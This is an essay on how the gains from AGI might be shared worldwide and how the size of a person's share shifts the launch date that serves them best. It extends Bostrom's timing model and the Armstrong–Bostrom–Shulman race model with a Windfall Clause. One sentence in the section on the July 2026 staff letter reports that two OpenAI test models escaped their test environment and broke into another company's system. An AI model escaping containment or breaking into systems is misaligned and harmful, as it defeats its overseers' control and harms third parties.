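The first computers relied on systems of logic that Leibniz and Boole had worked out long before. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call this kind of inheritance the "global tree of knowledge", the stock of ideas and methods that people in many countries have built up over thousands of years. AI developers also depend on people working now, including miners, teachers, researchers, and the writers of the text on which the models train. The argument from contribution goes as follows:

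1. People in many countries contributed to what made AGI possible.
2. Those who profit from a joint effort owe its contributors a fair return.
3. Many contributors have not yet received one.

One objection to the second premise comes from Nozick. In his example, neighbours set up a loudspeaker system and take turns running it for a day. A man who has enjoyed listening from his window has not agreed to give up a day of his own, and Nozick thinks the others have no right to force him to. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers, unlike the man at the window, collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. That seems enough to create some obligation, though perhaps not one that a court should enforce.

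The third premise is harder to defend, because developers and their suppliers have already paid many of the contributors. An electrician who wires a restaurant for a fair fee has no claim to its profits when it becomes famous. Much the same is true of an engineer at the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, if her salary is fair. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that companies give something back through wages, taxes and purchases, but doubt that everyone has received a fair amount.

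A Peruvian blogger whose posts helped train the system has a better claim than the engineer, because nobody paid her or asked her permission. How much she should get is hard to say, because the system would hardly be worse without her posts but could not exist without the writing of millions of people like her. If a court awarded a tenth of an annual profit of $1.2 trillion to the world's six billion internet users, each would receive $20.

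A miner who earns $5 a day for dangerous work is probably not paid fairly. His complaint is mainly about how the world economy treats him rather than about AGI, since it would be the same if the metal he mines went into washing machines. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes a wider pattern in which labour and resources from poorer countries sustain technology that mainly serves rich ones. Data centres can also harm places far from the users they serve. A village that loses its water to a data centre deserves compensation for the damage, even if the company paid for the land.

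Some people, such as infants and the inhabitants of remote islands, seem to have contributed nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that since nobody can measure each person's contribution, the best practical course is to let everyone benefit. They also mention the older idea, held by Thomas Paine, that the uncultivated earth belongs to everyone. On that view, even an infant has a claim to some of the return on natural resources, such as the copper in a data centre.

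Sharing the gains with everyone is sensible when people's contributions differ by small amounts that nobody can measure, but some of the differences are large. People in rich countries have probably written more of the text online and done more of the research. If payments depended on contributions, a retired professor in Boston might get far more than a nurse in Peru.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's other argument from the tree of knowledge avoids this problem. Merton, the sociologist who described the priority rule, also described a norm of "communalism", under which those who draw on the common pool of knowledge should add to it. A developer could usually add to it by publishing its research. If publication would be dangerous, the developer could instead provide useful services or pay for education and health care. This would benefit children who have contributed nothing yet but may contribute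 later. The developer would still be largely free to decide where the money went, so the norm gives no particular child a claim.

### Justice between countries

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a rich country, according to UNICEF figures that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite. She did nothing to deserve this, and many people think it unfair for that reason alone. People disagree more about whether the unfairness gives anyone else a duty to help. Nozick, for instance, would say that people who did not cause it cannot rightly be forced to help her.

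Charles Beitz and Simon Caney argue that principles of justice like those within a country should apply to the whole world. John Rawls had proposed that economic inequalities within a society should work to the advantage of its worst-off members. Beitz and Caney see no good reason to apply this principle only within a country, because the world economy also shapes people's lives and has rules they must obey. Thomas Pogge adds that some of these rules harm the poor. For example, other countries let whoever holds power in a state sell its oil and minerals, even if he seized power in a coup. Pogge thinks the rich countries that uphold such rules owe the poor more than charity.

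Rawls himself did not apply his principle between countries. In *The Law of Peoples* he imagines two countries that start out equally rich. One industrialises, and the other prefers a more leisurely life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, but Rawls thinks it would be wrong to tax it for the benefit of the second. He does recognise a duty to help societies that cannot sustain decent institutions, but the duty ends once they can.

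Thomas Nagel also limits what governments owe to foreigners. He thinks that people owe each other economic equality only if they live under the same state, which makes laws in their name and forces them to obey. He thinks we owe everyone else "minimal concern", such as help if they face starvation or an early death from an easily preventable disease. David Miller, too, thinks we owe less to foreigners than to fellow citizens. But if a state cannot protect its people's basic rights, he thinks the responsibility may pass to others who can.

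We can apply these philosophers' principles to a country that leads in AGI, though they were not writing about it. Suppose the country has 350 million people and gains $21 trillion a year from the launch, or $60,000 each. About one person in ten worldwide lives on less than $3 a day. The country could give each of them another $3 a day for about $900 billion a year, or roughly $2,600 per citizen. This might satisfy Nagel and Miller. If the country instead divided the $21 trillion equally among everyone on Earth, each of its citizens would keep only about $2,600.

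Beitz and Caney would not necessarily require equal division, because an inequality can benefit the worst off if it encourages people to produce more. Before the launch, this could justify promising large rewards to those who build AGI. Once machines do most of the work, it is harder to see whom the rewards would encourage. Caney also thinks companies and individuals can themselves have duties of justice, so the developer might have to share its gains even if its government did nothing.

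On Pogge's view, the leading country would first have to examine the rules it imposes on others. An export ban that made the whole world poorer, and foreigners most of all, would be very hard to defend. Rawls's example also supports the leading country less than it seems to. His leisurely country chose not to industrialise, whereas Peru never had a realistic chance to build AGI, and a country under a chip export ban would have even less of one.

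The weaker duties could also become much more demanding after AGI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that the standard for a minimally decent life depends on the technology of the time. Nobody in 1900 had a right to antibiotics. If AGI made ageing cheap to treat, a death at 75 might count as an early death from an easily preventable disease, and Nagel's minimal concern would then cover it. Beitz and Nagel could then agree that everyone should have the treatment, even if they still disagreed completely about how to divide the money. This would be a substantial agreement, since longer life may be the biggest gain from AGI.

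Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that when governments fail to act, the duty can pass to whoever controls the technology. A developer might object that governments should pay for all this, and it could fairly complain about doing other people's share of the work. But if it refused to help, people could die waiting for the right institution to act.

### When generosity costs almost nothing

In the early 1600s, the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than a century to protect their business. In 1959, a Volvo engineer invented the modern three-point seat belt, and the company let other carmakers use it for free. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that these belts have saved roughly 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

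Most people would agree that if you can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, you ought to do it. An AI developer could object that the sacrifice is large, since building AGI may cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that we should judge the sacrifice relative to the good it does. The timing of the spending also matters, because the developer will have spent most of the money before it has anything to share. Letting another patient use a finished treatment, for example, may cost very little, but investors might never have paid to develop it if they had expected to give everything away.

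If AGI makes some people rich enough, they could help everyone else with a trivial part of their wealth. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) imagines one slightly generous person who owns 1,000 galaxies and gives away 0.1% of them, enough for every person alive to have about ten solar systems. This is roughly right, since 0.1% would be one galaxy, and a galaxy like ours has at least 100 billion stars. Bostrom thinks at least one of the significant investors in today's leading AI companies is probably that generous. Charities that own part of a developer could do the same, as could governments through their aid budgets.

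Bostrom and colleagues think that whether a super-rich country gives anything could matter far more than how much it gives. In their example, a country could give everybody in the world an excellent life with 0.1% of its output, so going from nothing to 0.1% would matter more than going from 0.1% to 10%.

A country would have to become extraordinarily rich to pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year with 0.1% of its output. US output is about $30 trillion a year, and 0.1% of that would be less than $4 per person. If output rose a hundredfold, it would be about $370 per person. To reach $40,000, the United States would need to produce about 11,000 times as much as it does now. That would take more than 300 years at 3% growth a year, or less than 14 years if output doubled every year.

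Bostrom himself cautions that we may not get the galaxies, because other civilisations may have claims to them or because our world may be a computer simulation. He also says that states, charities and generous people might behave differently after such profound changes. A billionaire who gives freely today, for example, might come to care about other things over the next thousand years. Ten solar systems would satisfy almost any taste for comfort, but they would not satisfy positional wants, such as the wish to own more than one's neighbour.

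A government that wanted to be generous would also have to raise the money. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2026) models how productive AI would have to be to fund payments worth 11% of US output. If the government captures about 15% of the income that AI brings to the owners of capital, AI would have to make the tasks it can automate about 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation did. If the government captures a third of that income, 3.2 times would be enough, so in this model more effective taxation can make up for less productive AI. A government with no AI developer to tax would presumably find it even harder to fund such payments.

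Epsilon-magnanimity also covers only wants to which people have little objection apart from the resources needed to meet them. Few people would object to curing a foreign child's malaria, but the leading country might refuse to give a rival power a solar system, even if it had billions to spare, because the rival could build weapons there. This kind of generosity is therefore more likely to give outsiders medicine and comfort than power.

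Gifts can also leave people dependent. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists technological self-determination as one of the usual reasons for sharing AI's benefits internationally. A country that receives money every year but cannot run or repair the systems it relies on has gained very little self-determination.

### Putting citizens first

A government may reply that its job is to look after its own people. It answers to them at elections, and their taxes pay for the schools, courts and power lines the developer relies on. The world may also work better if each government looks after its own population than if all of them try to look after everyone. This last reason is weaker when some governments can't protect their people, or when one country has most of the world's wealth.

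In reply to a critic of his timing paper, Bostrom said that voters and governments care relatively little about what happens to people in other countries. This describes how governments behave and doesn't show that they are right, but it does make it unlikely that a leading country would share much purely out of concern for foreigners. Bostrom points out that if the project belonged to the US government, 95.8% of the world's people would have no ownership or influence.

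It is often reasonable to favour one's own when choosing whom to help, but much less reasonable when choosing whom to endanger. A father may spend his savings on his daughter's education even if other children need the money more, but he may not drive at 100 miles an hour past another school to get her to hers on time.

A launch can involve both kinds of favouritism. Suppose again that the country has 350 million people, and that restricting how the developer uses its system would reduce the launch risk from 2% to 1% without delaying the launch, but would cost the country $50 trillion in profits. Without the restrictions, there would be 82 million more expected deaths, 78.5 million of them (about 96%) abroad, while the country's citizens would keep all the extra profit.

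If the government values a citizen's life at $10 million and a foreigner's at nothing, it should refuse the restrictions. They would cost $50 trillion, and the 3.5 million expected deaths they would prevent among its citizens are worth $35 trillion to it. But if it valued a foreigner's life at even 2% of a citizen's, it should accept them. A person can therefore think a refusal would be wrong without believing that governments must treat everyone equally.

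The country could still favor its own citizens by a wide margin when dividing the gains. If it owed every foreigner $10,000 for the risk and paid over 20 years, it would spend about $3.9 trillion a year, leaving each citizen about $49,000 a year from the launch.

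## How a person's share changes the launch date that serves them best

How much a person stands to gain from AGI affects when she should want it launched. If she expects a large share, she goes without it for every year of delay and might die before it comes. But if the launch kills everyone, she gets nothing, which gives her a reason to let the safety work continue.

### Bostrom's trade-off

Bostrom first compares launching at once with never launching. On his figures, an immediate launch with a launch risk of x gives the average person 1,400 × (1 − x) expected years of life, which is more than the 40 she has left without AGI as long as x is below about 97%. This doesn't justify a 97% risk, because she could wait for a safer launch, though some people would die in the meantime.

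His fuller model weighs the two effects using these quantities:

- m0 and m1 are a person's yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch. Bostrom sets them at 1/40 and 1/1,400, or 2.5% and 0.07%.
- p0 is the launch risk today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105.
- d is the discount rate, which is how much less a person values a year of life for each year she has to wait for it.
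- q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after the launch.

Suppose a developer could launch today but considers waiting another month. Everyone gets a month more of ordinary life, and the launch becomes slightly safer. But some people die before it happens, and the benefits reach the others a month later. While the risk is high, a month of safety work removes a lot of it, so waiting is worthwhile. Later there is less risk left to remove. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

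p* = [(m0 + d) − (m1 + d)q0/q1] / (m0 + d + r)

The delay needed to get there is (1/r) ln(p0/p*), or written out in full:

t* = (1/r) ln[p0(m0 + d + r) / ((m0 + d) − (m1 + d)q0/q1)]

If the risk is already below p*, the best delay is zero. But if the launch risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, d is 3%, and life after the launch would be twice as good as now, the best delay is 6.7 years. The risk would still be about 25% by then, but in this model the prospect of a very long life justifies taking it.

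Bostrom's conclusion that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer earlier dates follows from the same formula. The best delay is only three months for a person with 10 years left to live, but 8.4 years for someone with 60 years left. Poverty lowers q0, a person's quality of life before the launch. For a poor person with the average 40 years left, whose life would become four times as good after a launch, the best delay is 5 years. It is 8 years for a comfortable person with the same time left whose life would become only one and a half times as good.

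The model probably overstates how soon young people should want the launch, because it gives each person the same chance of dying every year. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has roughly the yearly mortality that Bostrom expects everyone to have after AGI. She could wait a decade or two with very little risk of dying.

### When shares are unequal

Each of Bostrom's tables uses a single ratio of q1 to q0 for the whole population. The table here extends his model by applying his formula with ratios that vary according to a person's share of the gains, so he is not responsible for the results. It keeps the 50% starting risk and the 10% yearly decline, and everyone in it has 40 years left to live without AGI.

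| Quality of life after the launch, compared with before | Best delay if d is 3% | Launch risk by then | Best delay if d is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 11.3 years | 15% | 9.4 years |
| 2 times as good | 6.7 years | 25% | 9.2 years |
| 4 times as good | 5.0 years | 30% | 9.2 years |
| 10 times as good | 4.1 years | 32% | 9.1 years |
| Unlimited | 3.6 years | 34% | 9.1 years |

A person's share changes her best launch date by more than seven years if she discounts the future at 3%, but by only about three months if she doesn't discount it. Without discounting, life after the launch is worth 35 times as much as life before it because it is 35 times as long. The years before the launch are such a small part of the total value that a better life afterwards hardly changes the best date. At a discount rate of 3%, the later centuries count for almost nothing. The 1,400 years then count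 as about 33 years and the remaining 40 as about 18, so a longer life alone makes the future less than twice as valuable, and the quality of that life matters a great deal.

Even with discounting, increases in a person's share matter less as the share grows. Going from 2 to 4 shortens the best delay by 1.7 years, but going from 10 to infinity shortens it by only about six months. Bostrom notes this limit too. Once life after the launch is far better than life now, a person mostly wants to maximise her chance of reaching it, which doesn't depend on how much better it is.

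The person who gains more from a launch can have the lower ratio. Suppose a launch takes a lawyer in the leading country from 4 to 10 on some scale of well-being, and takes the nurse in Peru from 1 to 4. The lawyer gains twice as much, but the nurse's life becomes four times as good, compared with two and a half times for the lawyer. If they are equally healthy, the nurse should therefore want the earlier launch. National advantage doesn't necessarily make citizens of a rich country more impatient than foreigners, because those citizens already have more to lose.

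If today's risk were below 15%, everyone in the table should want to launch at once, whatever their share. They disagree only when the risk is higher.

### People who get nothing from a launch

All these calculations assume that everyone gets the longer life. An outsider who can't afford the treatment, and whose life doesn't otherwise improve, has the same mortality and quality of life after a successful launch as before it. The formula then has a zero in the denominator, so her best delay is infinite. A launch offers her no benefit and might kill her, so she should oppose it at any risk above zero.

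A person who would gain only a little from a launch should be willing to wait for it. If it left her lifespan unchanged but made her life 10% better, her best delay would be about 26 years, when the risk would be down to 3%. A longer life can make up for a worse one. The bookkeeper who loses her job to the machines might live for centuries at three-quarters of her present quality of life, and with a 3% discount rate, she should still want a launch after 16.5 years. If her life would be less than about 56% as good as it is now, she should never want one.

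The nurse's father, who is 75, might have 10 years left. If a launch would bring him the treatment and make his life twice as good, he should want it in three months. If it would make his life twice as good without lengthening it, he should want it in 5.6 years, and if he would get nothing, he should never want it. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off people favours an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. This is true only if they get the gains. If the treatments went mainly to the rich, giving priority to the poor would favour delay.

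The model also requires q1 to be positive, so it leaves out futures worse than death. One of Bostrom's critics thinks such futures are quite likely if powerful people get AI systems to obey them and use those systems to dominate everyone else. That risk would fall almost entirely on outsiders and would give them, but not the participants, a further reason to want a later launch.

### A prize for being first

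Waiting may also carry a risk that only participants face. If a rival launches first, they still get the medicine but lose the glory, which depends on being first, and probably much of the profit. The prize is the part of their gain that they would lose this way. Suppose a rival would launch first at a constant yearly rate, k, and that its launch would be just as risky as theirs. This is a second extension to Bostrom's model, which contains nothing like it.

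Let F be the quality of a participant's life after the launch if she wins the prize, S its quality if a rival does, and let q0 be 1. Launching today is best for her if

k > [(m1 + d) + F × r × p0 − F(m0 + d)(1 − p0)] / [(F − S)(1 − p0)]

The top line is her net gain from waiting, leaving aside the prize. It adds the value of another stretch of ordinary life to the safety gained, then subtracts what she loses to mortality and discounting in the meantime. The bottom line is what she loses if the rival launches first, multiplied by the chance that she would have survived her own launch.

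For a participant with F = 10 and S = 2, and the other numbers as before, the condition becomes k > (0.031 + 0.527 − 0.275) / (8 × 0.5), or about 7% a year. A year of safety work would reduce the risk from 50% to 45%, which improves her chance of surviving the launch by a tenth. But she also has a 2.5% chance of dying during the year, and she discounts the benefits by 3%, which leaves little gain to outweigh the danger of losing the prize. If k is 2%, her best delay falls from 4.1 years to 2.5. At 5% it is about 10 months, and above 7% she should launch at once.

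An outsider with a ratio of 2 and no prize to lose would want to wait 6.7 years. That wait is worth 39.5 discounted years of life at today's quality to her, compared with 32.6 for an immediate launch. She would therefore lose the equivalent of about 7 years of life if the launch happened on the participant's best date.

With k at 7%, the rival would take 14 years on average. Real rivals are probably much closer. Bostrom thinks it is unclear who is ahead at present, and that any lead is "a small number of months". If the participant expected her rival to take about a year, she should launch at once unless the launch risk was above 89%.

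However, winning probably wouldn't make her life five times as good as coming second would. She could buy most of the same things in second place, so the figure of 10 suits only someone who cares enormously about being first. The next table shows how soon a rival must be coming to make an immediate launch best for participants with smaller prizes and S = 2.

| Quality of life with the prize (F) | If the risk falls 10% a year | If the risk falls 10% a month |
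|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Within 14 months | Within 27 days |
| 3 | Within 4.7 years | Within 3.3 months |
| 10 | Within 14 years | Within 8 months |

When safety work is slow, even a small benefit from being first can justify launching early. Someone whose life would be only 10% better for being first should still launch at once if she expects the rival to launch within 14 months.

The speed of safety work greatly affects the best launch date. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after a developer has built AGI and before it launches, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help them. He thinks this very rapid progress might last for weeks or months and be followed by about a year of fast progress. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to build AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

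Participants with small prizes could follow this advice even with a rival close behind, but those with large prizes could not do so for long. If the risk fell by 10% a month and the rival was expected in a year, the participant with F = 10 should wait about two months and launch at a risk of about 40%. The outsider should want to wait 2.2 years, until the risk was 3%. Without a rival, the participant should wait 2 years, so nearly all of her disagreement with the outsider comes from her fear of losing the prize to the rival.

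The participant's preferred date matters more than the outsider's, because participants control the pause. Bostrom says that technical difficulty and competitive investment largely determine when AGI becomes possible, but company leaders and officials may be able to choose how long to wait before deploying it. He also suggests using safety tests to decide when to launch, but warns that they are only useful if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. If a test showed a 60% risk, the outsider should want to wait, but a participant who expected to lose a large prize within a year would have no selfish reason to.

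### Why participants might prefer to wait

Many participants are young and already rich, and both are reasons to wait longer. Suppose an engineer has 60 years left, and her life would be 1.5 times as good after a rival's launch and twice as good after her own company's. Without a rival, she should wait 8.4 years, longer than the typical outsider. But if she expects a rival to launch within 2.8 years, she should launch at once, so her youth and wealth don't justify waiting when a rival is only months behind.

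Participants would also lose the prize in a catastrophe, so those who want to enjoy their fortunes have a strong interest in safety as long as no rival can take the prize while they wait. In that case, even an unlimited prize shortens the best delay only to 3.6 years.

Bostrom sees a danger that healthy decision-makers would wait too long. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each generation of them might think it prudent to wait another few decades while old and sick people keep dying. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but that a single dominant developer or an international body might keep postponing the launch. Such delays could be as bad for the nurse's father as a reckless race.

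### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about slowing AI development. It had 1,134 signatures that day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next (Fortune, 2026). A copy of the list saved on the first day by a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of all the signatories on that list, 267 are anonymous.

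*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, describes the letter as urging the government to slow AI down, but it does not ask anyone to slow down now. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, points out that people could therefore sign without believing that the time to slow down had come, or holding any particular view of the dangers.

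Many of the signatories probably had a lot of money at stake. They include Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, who own large shares of the company. Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI own shares too. But the letter doesn't show how many of the signatories were shareholders or how much they owned.

The signatories of this letter weren't necessarily putting other people's interests ahead of their own. In the model, a participant with F = 10 should launch at once if a rival is close, but if an agreement held every rival back, she should want to wait 4.1 years. Waiting would make her prospects about 10% better than launching immediately, because the launch would be safer and she could still win the prize. A selfish participant could therefore refuse to slow down alone yet sincerely support an agreement to slow down together.

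The letter's signatories similarly argue that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, adds in a personal comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that no actor is willing to stop alone. Christian Ryan, who works at Anthropic, writes that as a foreign national he considers a US-backed effort essential for "the prosperity of all". His comment suggests concern for people outside the leading country, though it is little evidence of what the other thousand signatories think.

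The signatories also disagree among themselves. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers planning to a panicked response in a crisis. Fear may have influenced others. Gold notes that a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's system.

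Signing required little sacrifice, especially from those who signed anonymously. A developer would give better evidence of its motives if it had a finished system and a short lead, and used up the lead on safety work while a rival caught up. Bostrom considers such a pause relatively attractive, since it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when the rival arrives. But a participant with a large prize to lose should avoid it if she cares only about herself.

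The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that Dario Amodei is probably motivated more by glory and ambition than by money. His main evidence is the final paragraph of an essay in which Amodei describes the hard years ahead and says he believes "we can win". Häggström reads this as the words of a man who sees himself as a superhero. That reading is possible, but a leader who only wanted to encourage people might write the same thing. Amodei's signature on the letter is also inconclusive, because a person who wanted glory would prefer a coordinated delay to a reckless race, provided he still expected to come first.

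### Objections to the model

The most serious objection to Bostrom's model is that it counts only people who are alive now. A launch that kills everyone also prevents the lives of all who might have come later, and the formula gives them no weight. Häggström finds this striking because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make philosophers care about the far future. Bostrom says openly that he leaves out future generations, and has told critics that he had planned to analyse them too but set this aside to avoid making the paper even longer. He thinks working out what one moral view implies is useful even if the truth is a mixture of several.

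Even modest concern for future people would make the best delay much longer. One critic proposed assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. Without discounting, and with the same quality of life before and after the launch, the best delay in the earlier example is 9.4 years, and people live about 910 more years on average. Giving up 10% of those years, which leaves 819, would allow a delay of 19.6 years and reduce the launch risk from 19% to 6%. For a reader who cares at least this much about the future, the delays in the tables are too short.

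Bostrom allows in a footnote that launch risk can also mean the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Another critic objects that the model then equates a 25% chance that everyone dies with the certain death of a quarter of the world's people, about 2 billion, in exchange for very long lives for the rest. Most people would find that exchange horrifying, but if they care at all about future generations, they should think the gamble even worse, because the survivors of the exchange could at least have children.

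Bostrom answers that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match. He adds that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, and the exchange would produce extremely unequal outcomes. The first reply seems weaker for participants, since a developer that launches AGI at a 25% risk is doing more than allowing something to happen. The second is fair, but it also counts against a launch that succeeds but gives most people nothing.

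Critics also complain that Bostrom treats AGI as almost the only way to live much longer. He considers a sharp fall in mortality before the launch but does not estimate how likely it is. If ordinary medicine doubled the average remaining life to 80 years, the best delay for a person with a ratio of 2 would rise from 6.7 years to 9.5. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, though he notes that progress has been slow.

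Some people may not want a much longer life. Häggström suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom thinks people's doubts about long life come largely from the poor health and loneliness that now go with old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This shows that old people value the time they have left, but not that they would risk it for centuries more.

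Even a correct calculation of someone's interests would not give anyone else the right to act on it. Häggström complains that the paper does not mention consent. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but a developer should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before it launches.

Most of that majority would have to be outsiders, who would vote according to what they expected to receive. If they based their votes on the model, with a 50% risk falling by 10% a year, those who expected nothing would never agree to a launch. Those who expected only a longer life would agree after 11.3 years, and those who also expected a life twice as good would agree after 6.7. If developers needed outsiders' consent, the participants in the greatest hurry would have the strongest selfish reason to share.

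## How the division of benefits affects a race to launch first

A participant who fears that a rival will take the prize has a selfish reason to launch early, and so does her rival. If one team cuts its safety work to gain a month, the other may cut its own to win the month back, and both could end up taking a risk that neither would have accepted alone. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use a simple mathematical model to work out how far teams would cut safety in such a race.

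### The race model

Each team has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and ideas. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score launches first. Its launch succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster, so the launch risk is 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe launch is as bad as a disaster. The model doesn't cover teams that hate each other so much that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

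Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and a maximum, μ. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, this will rarely change who wins, but if μ is 0.1, it could always do so. The authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. With μ at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
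|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually increases the danger, partly because the best two teams are then likely to be closer in capability. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

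Teams that know nothing about capabilities, including their own, are the safest, because they can't tell whether a shortcut would change the result. If two teams know they are level, either can win by being slightly more reckless than the other. But full information is sometimes safer than partial information. With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 0.2, the risk is 44% if each team knows only its own capability and 19% if each also knows the other's.

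Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, also find that information about rivals can raise or lower the risk. A leader can relax if it learns that its rival is far behind, but not if it learns that the rival is level. They add that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

### Two teams that know each other's capabilities

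The case of two well-informed teams is simple enough to derive. Suppose the leader is ahead by D and chooses safety s. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − D, and its payoff would then be about s − D. If it stays behind, the leader launches successfully with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the second team. Staying behind is at least as good if

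(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, or s ≤ D/e

So the leader can afford safety of D/e, up to the maximum of 1, which is the result in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Suppose the leader's lead, D, stays at 0.2 while enmity varies. If enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4 and the probability of disaster falls to 60%. The second team could then win only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of success. That is no better for it than a 40% chance that the leader succeeds, an outcome it values half as much as its own success. If enmity is 0.2, the leader can be completely safe and the probability of disaster is 0.

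This is the safest result that two selfish teams could reach without an agreement, and they could do worse. If the second team abandoned all precautions, the leader would have to keep its own safety at 0.2, however low the enmity was, or lose to a team that was certain to cause a disaster. The second team would gain nothing by this, so Armstrong and colleagues are right not to expect it from a sensible rival, but the leader would have to be confident that its rival was sensible.

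### What a shared prize would change

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They don't discuss dividing the proceeds, so the next step is an interpretation of their model, not one of its results. Suppose the losing team is sure to receive a fraction f of the winner's payoff after a safe launch. A rival's success is then worth f to it, so 1 − e = f, and

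e = 1 − f

The leader can now choose a safety level of D/(1 − f). With D at 0.2, the probability of disaster is 80% if the loser gets nothing, 78% if it gets a tenth as much as the winner, 60% if it gets half as much and 0 if it gets 80% as much. A small share barely reduces the risk. Under the illustrative brackets of the Windfall Clause, a company with profits of $3 trillion would give away about 12% of them. Even if the loser valued each dollar of that gift as much as the winner valued a dollar of profit, the risk would fall only to 77%.

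The fraction f compares what the two outcomes are worth to the team, not how much money changes hands. If the winner paid a third of its profits to the loser, it would keep two-thirds, and the loser would have half as much as the winner. Paying four-ninths would bring f to 80%. A smaller payment might be enough if the people in charge were already so rich that extra money meant little to them.

The fear of losing the prize therefore matters in a race, as it does when choosing the best launch date for one person. A participant whose life would be ten times as good after winning, but only twice as good after a rival's launch, has an f of 20%. If the second team were made up of such people, a leader ahead by 0.2 would launch at a risk of 75%. If winning made their lives only 10% better than losing, the leader could be completely safe.

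The key factor in this formula is how the runner-up would fare. Google owns almost 14% of Anthropic, so it would get some of the profits if Anthropic launched first. If Anthropic were slightly ahead, this stake would make Google a little less desperate and let Anthropic be a little more careful. It wouldn't help if Google were ahead, because it gives Anthropic no share of Google's profits.

Money is the easiest gain to share. Even without an agreement, the losing team would benefit from new medicines and cheaper services if the winner sold them abroad and to competitors. But the teams couldn't share being first or military superiority over a rival, because these are positional goods, although the public could give the runner-up some credit. If glory and power over rivals made up 30% of the winner's payoff, enmity would still be 0.3 after the teams had shared everything else equally. With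 D at 0.2, the risk would be 33%.

Allies may need less compensation than rivals. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper on races between states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) think Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to catch up with a new American weapon, whereas Russia might. Even without any payment, Britain has less to fear from American weapons, and it would be hard to give a rival the same confidence by offering it a share of the profits.

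Sharing the technology may do more harm than sharing the proceeds. Bostrom warns in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that publishing source code and scientific results could make the race so close that no team could win while using a safety method that slowed it down. In the formula, openness could reduce the lead (D) as well as enmity (e). If it halved enmity from 1 to 0.5 but cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.05, the leader's safety would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. Transferring money after the launch would not affect the lead.

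### When rival firms would sign a Windfall Clause

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the race model with a promise that the winner will give a fixed share of the prize to good causes. Firms may value these gifts less than money they keep. The promise takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm risks being the only one bound by it.

The standard example has two firms, with μ at 2 and enmity at 0.5. Without the clause, each firm has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 23%, so each expects a payoff of about 0.58. If both promise to give away the whole prize, neither has any reason to hurry, and the launch is completely safe. A firm should therefore sign if it values the prize going to good causes at least 58% as much as keeping it.

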